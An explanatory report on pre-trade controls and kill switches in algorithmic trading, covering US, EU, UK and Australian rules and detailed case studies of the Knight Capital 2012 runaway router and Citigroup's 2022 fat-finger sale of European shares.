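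At least once a year, a US broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. The certification is based on periodic tests, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers. In the EU, the risk management function writes a yearly validation report, internal audit examines it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it.

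A certification gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the controls work, but it doesn't prove that they do. Brokers had to comply with the rule from July 2011, and the SEC later found that Knight Capital had breached it in its August 2012 failure. FINRA's 2026 oversight report criticised firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and had not documented why they thought them reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. Firms should also document changes to the limits during the day, as the consultancy ACA Group notes in *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

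### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The main recent development in the EU is ESMA's briefing, which interprets Article 15 but does not amend it. In the US, the SEC sought in July 2025 to extend the market access rule's existing record-keeping requirements without adding costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

A more ambitious SEC proposal followed in June 2026. *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would abolish Rule 611, which broadly prevents a venue from executing an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the market access rule among those that would need conforming amendments.

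The amendment is probably minor. The market access rule largely exempts brokers that route orders from one venue to another so that the first venue can comply with Rule 611. Without Rule 611, this exemption would have no purpose. Nothing suggests that the SEC wants to drop the credit thresholds or the checks for erroneous orders. The proposal still appears to be pending, since the SEC's *Comments on The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions* (2026) lists a meeting about it with the trading firm Virtu Financial on 12 November 2026.

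### Ten trading firms in the UK

Evidence on how well firms apply RTS 6 comes from the UK, which kept the standard after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then looked more closely at particular areas through a data request and meetings.

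The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. In most cases the firms had calibrated these controls to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018.

The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about algorithms to challenge how they traded, and some staff had a weak understanding of the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for a control. This causes problems when a control blocks an order and someone has to decide within minutes whether to release it.

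Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios. Some firms also tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and relied on post-trade surveillance to detect abusive behaviour. These firms may discover a manipulative pattern only after the algorithm has been trading for a while. At some firms, surveillance systems had not kept pace with the trading, and at some, a few staff had to handle a large volume of alerts.

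The FCA's finding that all ten firms had adequate controls is encouraging but limited. The sample is small, and the FCA does not say how it chose the firms. It relied heavily on documents that the firms had written themselves, and it does not describe testing any control with faulty orders. It also gives no figures for the limits or for how often they were triggered. Its follow-up seems modest. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they were making the required progress, and had sent no further data requests by September 2025.

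ESMA's 2024 review was less favourable, finding that most firms in the EU had built pre-trade controls into their trading but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. Together with FINRA's complaint about unreasonable thresholds, this suggests that most firms now have the controls, but that regulators know much less about whether the limits are set at the right level.

### What a limit can express

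A firm can turn a rule into a limit if a program can check compliance before the order leaves, using only the order and the firm's own data. Such limits can cover price, size, message rate and exposure, or use lists of permitted traders and instruments. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a widely used standard for electronic trading messages, has numeric codes for the checks in Article 15, with 1 for a price check and 2 for a check on the order's value.

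A pre-trade control cannot check the purpose of an order. Suppose two traders each send an order to buy 500 shares at €9.98. One wants the shares, and the other plans to cancel as soon as the order has made demand look stronger than it is. The price, quantity and direction are identical, so the control would treat both orders the same way. A firm could cap the proportion of orders that a program cancels, but a cap low enough to catch a careful manipulator would also restrict honest market makers.

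Both sets of rules supplement pre-trade checks with surveillance. The SEC requires pre-trade checks only for legal requirements that a firm must meet before entering an order. For the rest, it requires that surveillance staff receive trade reports. RTS 6 requires firms to search all their orders and trades automatically for signs of manipulation, but the alerts can arrive as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual.

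A fixed limit also cannot account for the combined effect of many orders, because that effect depends on how other traders react. If ten firms each sell €2 million of the same share within a minute, each may be well inside its exposure limit while the price collapses. No firm can see the others' orders in advance, so none can include them in its check. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits for the changing impact of their orders at different price and liquidity levels, but firms can only estimate this impact, and their estimates are least reliable when markets are under stress.

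An exposure limit can still reduce the damage from an error, even when the error goes unnoticed. When an AI model misreads a takeover headline, as in the earlier example, the firm's controls can't detect that the takeover isn't happening, but they can stop the buying at €3 million.

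## Knight Capital in 2012: how a firm stops its own trading system

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

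Knight had no automatic limit that could stop the faulty orders as they left the firm, so its staff had to stop the program themselves. Senior staff saw unwanted shares accumulating when the market opened, but the orders continued for 45 minutes.

### How 212 orders became 4 million executions

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received parent orders from Knight's other systems, split them into child orders and sent these to trading venues. SMARS still contained the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

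When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded by the child orders and stopped the code from sending more once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which disabled it for Power Peg. Knight didn't notice because it did not retest Power Peg. For example, if a hypothetical parent order were for 300 shares and each child order for 100, the original Power Peg would have stopped after three executions, but the version left on the servers after 2005 would have kept sending child orders.

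This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no field in an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate only the new function.

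Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened. Between about 8:01 that morning and the 9:30 open, customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them.

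After the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router, SMARS. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 executions per parent order, of about 100 shares each. An SEC press release (2013) gives the figure as 4 million orders, but the settlement order gives it as 4 million executions and puts the number of orders SMARS sent only at "millions".

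### A monitoring screen that could not stop orders

Knight's other systems checked orders for errors before passing them to SMARS, its order router. The 212 parent orders were correct at that point, so these checks found no errors. The fault arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

SMARS had a price cap that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. The cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had, it would have helped only partly, because a faulty order at a normal price passes a price check. It would probably have blocked some orders in the 37 stocks where the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

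The unwanted shares went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order. Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million on the account, covering both shares bought and shares sold short (sold without owning them). By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, and at that rate they would have exceeded the limit within the first second. Knight had not linked the limit to the systems that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop SMARS from trading.

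Staff watched positions on a screen called PMON, which showed trades after they had happened. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. During heavy trading it lagged and showed inaccurate figures. A faster screen that displayed the limits would have given a clearer warning, but someone would still have had to find the source of the orders and switch it off, because PMON was not connected to order entry. Finding the source was harder because the positions in the 33 Account came from several places.

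Knight did have automatic stops elsewhere. One trading group had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, the market-making desk lost nearly $7.5 million because it was still using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise when trading began on Monday. Knight then changed the market-making system so that it stopped quoting once it had received an execution. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, because Knight did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

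### Removing the new code from seven working servers

Knight's technology team tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had been handling orders correctly, presumably because they suspected the most recent change.

Going back to the old software on the seven servers made the problem worse. That software had been safe only as long as no order carried the flag, but orders with the flag kept arriving and activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

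Knight's team could have stopped the erroneous orders by disconnecting SMARS from the market, without first knowing about the flag, the counter or the eighth server. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, and the SEC concluded that it needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### The cost of each second

Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, Knight averaged about 1,480 executions and $170,000 of eventual loss per second. The table applies these averages to stops at different times.

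| Time of the stop | Executions so far | Unwanted positions, bought and sold short | Eventual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The true figures for the first minutes were probably lower, because only one server was faulty until the team removed the new code from the others. If the removal came halfway through and every faulty server then traded at the same rate, the first minute would have produced about 20,000 executions instead of 89,000. The loss column divides the final loss evenly over time, but Knight did not lose money at a steady $170,000 per second, since much of the loss depended on the prices at which it later got rid of the shares.

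Even with these reservations, a person who acted after one minute would have prevented most of Knight's loss, but tens of thousands of unwanted trades would already have gone through.

### Detection, diagnosis, authority and action

To override a trading system, someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it well enough to choose a response, have or get the authority to respond, and then act.

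Suppose an alert appears after 5 seconds, the person watching takes 25 seconds to decide that it is genuine and another 25 seconds to get permission to stop the system, and the stop itself takes 5 seconds. At Knight's average rate, that minute would allow 89,000 executions. Making the stop twice as fast would save 2.5 seconds and prevent about 3,700 of them. Authorising the person in advance would save 25 seconds and prevent about 37,000. The larger delays are likely to be in the decisions before the stop, although firms may be tempted to work on the stop itself because it is an engineering problem.

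Knight detected the problem quickly once the market had opened, but diagnosing it took up much of the time. A firm can shorten diagnosis by asking staff to find out only what they need to know to stop the system. Knight's team had to find out why SMARS was sending the orders before they could repair it, but they could have stopped it once they had established that the orders were wrong and came from SMARS.

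The narrower question matters even more for systems that use AI. The Australian regulator ASIC has warned that AI models can be so complex and opaque that their decisions are hard to understand, in a statement reprinted in Markets Media's *Australia to modernise trading system rules*. A procedure that requires staff to find the cause before they stop trading is useless if engineers need days to explain a model's trades.

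### What regulators mean by a kill switch

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Commission's rule on kill functionality, a firm must be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at one or all of the venues it uses. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and any clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

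Cancelling unexecuted orders does not by itself prevent new ones. If a program like SMARS produces 1,480 executions a second, and each order waits a hundredth of a second before it executes (an invented figure), only about 15 orders are waiting at any moment. Cancelling them would achieve almost nothing while the program kept running. Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the trading system where appropriate.

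Two other regulators define the kill switch more broadly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, uses the term for controls that stop trading or block users' access. Global Trading's *Australia considers mandating kill switches for AI algo development* includes ASIC's definition.

| Regulator | What a kill switch must do |
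| --- | --- |
| European Commission (RTS 6, Article 12) | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| PRA | Stop trading or block users' access, both by hand and automatically, with a person needed to restart |
| ASIC | Immediately suspend, limit or prohibit automated order processing, and suspend, limit, prohibit or cancel trading messages |

The broader definitions fit the Knight case better, because Knight mainly needed to stop the source of the orders. Cancelling matters more for a market maker, which may have thousands of quotes waiting in order books. If it shuts down its program without cancelling them, other traders can take the stale quotes.

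The same danger arises when a firm disconnects its system or its network fails, because the firm can then no longer send cancellations. Many venues offer cancellation on disconnection, in which the venue cancels a firm's waiting orders when the connection drops. The articles of RTS 6 on kill functionality, business continuity and real-time monitoring do not mention it. A drawback is that a network fault lasting half a second can remove all of a market maker's quotes and send them to the back of the queue when they return.

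### Two independent watchers and a five-second alert

Kill functionality helps only if someone notices that the firm needs to use it. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder whenever they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and the risk management function, or another independent risk control function, must do this monitoring. The second monitor may work for an outside company, but must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to them.

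Two watchers are needed because the trader knows best what the algorithm should be doing but also has the most to lose from a stop. The trader may hope that a losing position will recover, or hesitate to admit a mistake. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It also excludes IT functions, which it believes lack the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader. An arrangement like Knight's, in which the technology team led the response, would therefore not satisfy the requirement on its own.

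Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. The European Commission sets no numerical deadline for the human response, but staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible after an alert. A firm could meet the five-second limit and still take 45 minutes to stop a program, though a regulator would be unlikely to consider that timely.

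Several other duties in RTS 6 would have addressed weaknesses at Knight, although the standard came later and never applied to a US broker's trading at home. Firms must be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time, which PMON failed to do under load. They must also test their communication channels periodically so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. *General Organisational Requirements*, the opening chapter of RTS 6, requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill functionality or to be in contact at all times with someone who does.

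The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, the parallel standard for trading venues, requires them to monitor their members' orders in real time, both individually and in total, and to generate alerts within five seconds. A venue may therefore be the first to notice a runaway program and telephone the firm, which is why RTS 6 requires monitoring staff to be reachable at all times. However, a venue can monitor only the orders sent to it, and SMARS was sending child orders to several venues.

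### What remains after the orders stop

Stopping orders prevents further damage, but it leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken. When SMARS stopped, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. A kill switch could not have removed them, so the firm had to trade again to close them.

Most of the $460 million that Knight lost must have come from price changes in individual stocks rather than in the market as a whole. Knight had bought only about $350 million more in shares than it had sold short. If both sets of shares had moved with the market, a 1% fall would have cost about $3.5 million, and even a complete collapse in prices would have cost less than Knight lost. Knight's own orders had pushed some stocks' prices up or down, and closing the positions meant trading in the opposite direction.

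A firm in this situation has to choose how fast to close its positions. Selling quickly drives the price down, but selling slowly leaves the firm exposed to price changes for longer. Short positions are harder to keep open because the firm must deliver shares to the buyers by a fixed date. Many of Knight's faulty orders were short sales, and it had not arranged to borrow the shares.

Stopping a system can also create risks in trading that was working correctly. Suppose a market maker sells €1 million of an exchange-traded fund and plans to hedge by buying the shares that the fund holds. If someone triggers the kill switch after the sale but before the purchase, the firm is left with an unhedged short position. If the shares then rise by 2%, it loses €20,000. The PRA says that firms' risk managers must consider what happens if a malfunction stops trading, including exposures that rise beyond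 their limits and contracts that the firm can no longer fulfil.

When a firm stops its trading system, other traders lose liquidity. In the opening section's order book, the best prices were €9.99 for buyers and €10.01 for sellers. If both quotes came from one market maker and it withdrew them, the best prices would become €9.98 and €10.02, and the spread would widen from 2 cents to 4. One firm's departure from a heavily traded share may have little effect, but the FCA points out that algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity in many of the most actively traded markets, and a stop is most likely when prices are already moving fast. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

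This requirement can conflict with the need to stop quickly. An orderly withdrawal might mean cancelling quotes gradually and completing hedges first, which takes time that a firm with a runaway program does not have. A sensible plan would stop clearly wrong orders immediately and stop a strategy that is merely losing money more slowly.

A complete stop may also block the orders that the firm needs to reduce its positions. RTS 6 requires alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and these have to work when the main system is off. For instance, a firm could keep a separate connection for closing trades or have an agreement with another broker, and put a named person in charge of the arrangement.

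### When stopping at once is worth a false alarm

Since a needless stop is costly, staff may prefer to check an alert before acting. The right choice depends on how likely the alert is to be genuine and how much a delay would cost if it is.

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is genuine, *L* the extra loss from spending a minute checking a genuine alert, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

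At Knight's average rate, *L* is about $10 million. If a needless stop costs $100,000 (an invented figure), staff should stop trading at once whenever the chance of a genuine fault exceeds about 1%. At a smaller firm that would lose only $50,000 in a minute, with the same cost for a needless stop, stopping at once is justified only when that chance exceeds about 67%. The calculation assumes that a minute of checking is enough to tell whether the fault is genuine. It was not enough at Knight, so the case for stopping first was even stronger there.

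The same figures show why firms can't let every alarm stop trading. If a sensitive trigger causes ten needless stops a day at $100,000 each, it costs $250 million over 250 trading days, more than half of what Knight lost. Traders would also come to see stops as a nuisance and press for a less sensitive trigger, as they press for looser pre-trade limits when those block too many correct orders.

### Automatic triggers and human ones

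An automatic trigger can act within the first second, faster than any person can. It suits faults that a program can detect reliably, such as a strategy that has repeated too many times or an exposure far above what the firm intends. A person is better at judging unfamiliar events. If a share falls by 8% in a minute, a trader may know that the company has just issued a profit warning, while a trigger that measures only price would stop a program that was working correctly.

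The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, and in either case a person must restart trading. The execution throttle in RTS 6 also stops trading automatically and requires a person to restart it. Prolonging a needless stop by a few minutes usually does limited harm, whereas a program that restarts itself with the fault still present will resume the damage. The PRA also wants the written procedure to name the people who may restart trading and set out what they should consider first.

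How well an automatic trigger works depends on the quantity it measures. Suppose a faulty program makes ten purchases of 1,000 shares each, one at every price from €10.00 to €10.09, for an average of €10.045. The last price is now €10.09, so the firm's system shows a profit of €450 on the 10,000 shares. If the firm then sells them at an average of €9.99, it loses €550. A loss limit would have reacted too late, because the program's own buying raised the price and hid the loss. A limit on the size of the position would have counted the purchases as they happened.

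Knight could have made its $2 million limit on the 33 Account into such a trigger. At the average rate, it would have acted within a second. But the account also held positions from ordinary business, so such a low limit might have caused frequent false alarms. A separate account for executions that matched no parent order would have given a much clearer signal, since there should normally be almost none.

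### Stopping one strategy or the whole firm

Stops also differ in how much they cover. ESMA describes prepared responses to a monitoring alert. A firm can stop using an algorithm for one instrument, market or client, or stop using it altogether. It can also cancel orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill functionality.

A narrower stop does less harm to correct trading, but staff have to know more before they can use it:

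| What the firm stops | What staff must know first | What else stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One algorithm in one share | The algorithm and the share | Very little |
| One algorithm everywhere | The algorithm | Its correct trades in other shares |
| One router or desk | The part of the firm sending the orders | Everything else that relies on it |
| The whole firm | That something is seriously wrong | All trading, including hedges and clients' orders |

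Knight's router, SMARS, generally accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and Knight as a whole for about 10%. Disconnecting the router would therefore have interrupted far less trading than closing the firm's connections to the market. The faulty orders were in 154 stocks, too many to stop one at a time.

Firms can combine the approaches by shutting down more of the system in stages. Staff might first switch off the suspected algorithm. If the unwanted executions continue after five seconds, they could switch off the router, and if that fails too, disconnect the firm. Three steps of five seconds each would take only 15 seconds, if staff already have permission for all of them.

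This depends on knowing where each order came from, which is the purpose of the identification duty in Article 12. The firm also needs the power to act. If it rents its algorithms from an outside provider, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or terminate the trading without the provider's consent or help. Otherwise, the firm might have to call the provider's helpdesk, which could take longer than the 25 seconds for permission in the earlier example.

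### Rehearsing a stop

RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their business continuity arrangements every year. These must include a policy on using the kill functionality and arrangements for shutting down systems. The PRA expects firms to test periodically whether the kill switch works as intended and how quickly the procedure takes effect. A firm must also decide beforehand what will happen to orders that are already waiting. ESMA's 2026 briefing adds changes to kill-switch logic to the events after which firms should consider testing again.

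A useful rehearsal would start with a false order and end with the last execution, because testing only the button doesn't measure how long people take to decide. Rehearsals also carry risks. Knight lost $7.5 million because of leftover test data.

There is little public evidence on how well firms stop their own trading systems. The FCA's 2025 review of ten UK trading firms reported on testing, deployment and pre-trade controls, but its published findings do not mention kill functionality. Some findings are indirectly relevant. At some firms, the inventory of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, which would delay the response in an emergency. The firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades that they examined closely. This would catch many faults early, but it is not sufficient. Knight also installed its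 code in stages, and the fault arose on a server that it had missed.

US evidence has a similar gap. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends that brokers test whether their hard blocks work, but its chapter on the market access rule does not discuss kill switches. It does describe a weakness that resembles Knight's, in that some firms relied too heavily on separate control systems without considering them together. As a result, they failed to assess, for example, whether one customer was sending too many messages across different connections and venues. A person who had to stop that customer would first have to combine information from several screens.

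Australian firms already need kill switches for automated order processing, and the regulator, ASIC, has proposed requiring them for trading algorithms as well. ASIC estimates that algorithms account for 85% of trading in Australian listed shares, according to Global Trading. In its *Consultation Paper 386* (2025), ASIC planned to make the amended rules on 31 March 2026. In its response, also titled *Consultation Paper 386* (2025), the Law Council of Australia listed real-time monitoring first among its main concerns. It warned that some of the proposals would increase compliance burdens and could have unintended consequences for how markets function.

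None of these regulators has published how long firms take to stop a program in a drill, or how many needless stops they have each year. These figures would be the most useful for judging whether a firm could now stop its system faster than Knight, which took 45 minutes. Firms that follow the PRA's guidance should already be measuring how long a stop takes in a drill.

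## Citigroup in 2022: a trader who overrode the warnings

Citigroup's London broker-dealer had several automatic limits on orders on 2 May 2022, whereas Knight Capital had none on the orders leaving its router. A person also had to approve each Citigroup order. A trader there meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion and dismissed the warnings. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. The UK's financial regulators reconstructed the error in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

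### A value typed into the wrong field

That morning a client asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, a global share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to hedge part of it by selling a basket of European shares. A tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

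PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a $444 billion sale of 349 stocks in 13 European countries.

One field on the trader's screen normally displayed the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. This seemed to confirm the 58 million that the trader intended, so the trader went ahead. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

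### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56 PTE opened a window containing 711 warning messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages concerned hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest concerned soft blocks. PTE listed both kinds together.

The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". PTE did not require the trader to scroll down before choosing, so the trader could dismiss all 646 soft warnings with one click. At two seconds per message, reading the whole list would have taken about 24 minutes.

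A single line with the basket's total would have been more useful than the list. PTE had a soft block for baskets above $100 million, and the order triggered it. But the price feed was down, so the message said only that the total could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list.

The next window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", did show a total of about $196 billion across 291 remaining orders, nearly 3,400 times what the trader intended to sell. The trader clicked "OK". The regulators don't explain this mistake, and hidden lines can't account for it. Perhaps the trader thought the size was already settled and treated the window as a formality.

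ESMA recommends that traders retype an order's details before overriding a soft block, which might have helped here. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million as the value, and PTE could have rejected the order because the figures didn't match, but only if it compared the new figure with the correct total rather than with the faulty field.

### What the automatic limits stopped

The basket went from PTE to CitiSmart, Citigroup's execution system, which split the orders into smaller pieces. Automatic controls acted in both systems:

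| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

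The automatic controls stopped about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket. This percentage overstates how well they worked, because the market could never have absorbed most of those orders, and Citigroup still sold 24 times what the trader intended. The seven rejections were also partly luck, since they resulted from missing data and holiday market closures.

The trader's choice of execution algorithm probably limited the damage as much as any control did. The algorithm spread the orders over the rest of the day according to each share's usual trading volume, so it scheduled only a small part for sale in the first few minutes. Trying to sell everything immediately could have done far more harm.

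The hard blocks in PTE applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. PTE had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

A second missing control would also have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but applied it only to orders that bypassed the CitiSmart algorithms. Within 11 days of the error, it extended this block to the desk's algorithmic orders, added the $4 billion basket limit, and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

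A basket limit of $4 billion is still loose for a desk that wants to sell $58 million. If the trader had typed an extra zero in the correct field, the resulting $580 million basket would have passed. So would a basket of $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup actually sold. The basket limit works well for catching a value typed as a quantity, but the limits on each stock or a trader who reads the warning must catch smaller errors.

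Citigroup could have found the gap by following a test order through all its systems. The PRA found that it had tested its controls only within each system. Entering one obviously erroneous basket in a test environment would have shown that PTE blocked only part of it.

### Alerts that nobody passed on

CitiSmart began executing the orders at 08:56:40. Within six seconds it had produced 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The team that usually watched for these alerts was on leave. Six minutes before the error, the team had handed over to a desk whose main job was to monitor clients' orders.

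The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause. Its own monitoring tool linked the alerts to a single desk and trader.

Another team monitored trading for signs of disorder, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

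The trader had noticed the error at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk screen showed a short position of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a long position (one that gains when prices rise) of $1.075 billion. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake, and after several attempts cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

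Citigroup had been selling for almost 14 minutes, at an average of $1.7 million a second. At that rate, it sold about $350 million of shares between when the trader looked at the risk screen and when the order was cancelled. A faster way to cancel would have prevented some of these sales, but most of the delay came before anyone at Citigroup knew it was the seller.

### From Stockholm to an EU-wide inspection

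Share prices fell across Europe within minutes. Stockholm's main index was down 8% at one point but only 1.2% by 09:42 GMT, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022). Swedish shares worth €10,000 the day before would have sold for about €9,200 at the low and €9,880 after the recovery. Fortune (2022) reported that Belgium's index fell by more than 5% and the Dutch and French indices by about 3%.

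Turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges was €378 million in the eight minutes from 9:57 local time, about five times the average, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any of the trades, so people who had sold at the low could not reverse their sales.

The FCA says only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders. The timing makes it very likely that the orders triggered the fall, and the London holiday had left fewer traders to buy. Other sellers and their programs may have made it worse, but the published figures don't show by how much.

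The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covers weaknesses in Citigroup's controls going back to April 2018. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German firm €12,975,000, according to *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), and the Helsinki exchange fined Citigroup €350,000, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*.

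The crash also led EU regulators to ask whether other firms had similar gaps, and they first sent a sample of firms questionnaires about pre-trade controls. In January 2024, ESMA (2024) announced that national regulators across the EU would inspect these controls in more detail. The inspection would cover how firms calibrate their limits and use hard and soft blocks, how credit and risk limits work alongside these controls, who monitors them, and what happens when firms outsource trading to countries outside the EU.

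Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported that ESMA announced the end of the inspection on 2 July 2025. ESMA published its guidance in February 2026, almost four years after the crash.

### A second look at the same number

The trader approved the order three times, by clicking "Execute", overriding the warnings and confirming the total. Each time, Citigroup relied on the person who had made the mistake to notice it. The risk screen worked better because it displayed new information, the bank's position, which had the wrong sign.

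A confirmation step is more useful if it goes to someone else or shows the trader a figure calculated in a different way. Asking the same person to approve the same order again adds little, and may do harm if colleagues assume that an order approved three times must have been checked.

Automatic limits provided most of the containment in this case, but such limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2021, Citigroup's router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. Four months earlier, the bank had switched off a control that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug had disabled several others at the same time, including the check for duplicate orders. The disabled check produced no alert, so the exchange, rather than Citigroup, noticed the problem. By the time Citigroup's IT staff cancelled the parent order by hand, the router had generated 1,066,493 child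 orders.

### Alert fatigue

People who see many unimportant warnings may stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The PRA describes an earlier case on the same desk, in November 2020, when a trader closed a pop-up saying that some orders in a $12.5 million basket had price limits. The warning was correct, because a software change meant for clients' orders had also put limits on the bank's own. The basket took unusually long to execute. The trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

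The loss was minor, but Citigroup had little chance of spotting the habit of overriding warnings. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate.

Ignoring any single warning can be reasonable. If a trader sees 20 warnings a day and one in 5,000 is important, an important one appears about once a year. Reading each warning for 30 seconds would take about 42 hours a year, and dismissing them all unread would be the right decision 99.98% of the time. Telling the trader to be more careful is unlikely to change this. The firm would do better to count overrides and remove or redesign the warnings that traders almost always dismiss.

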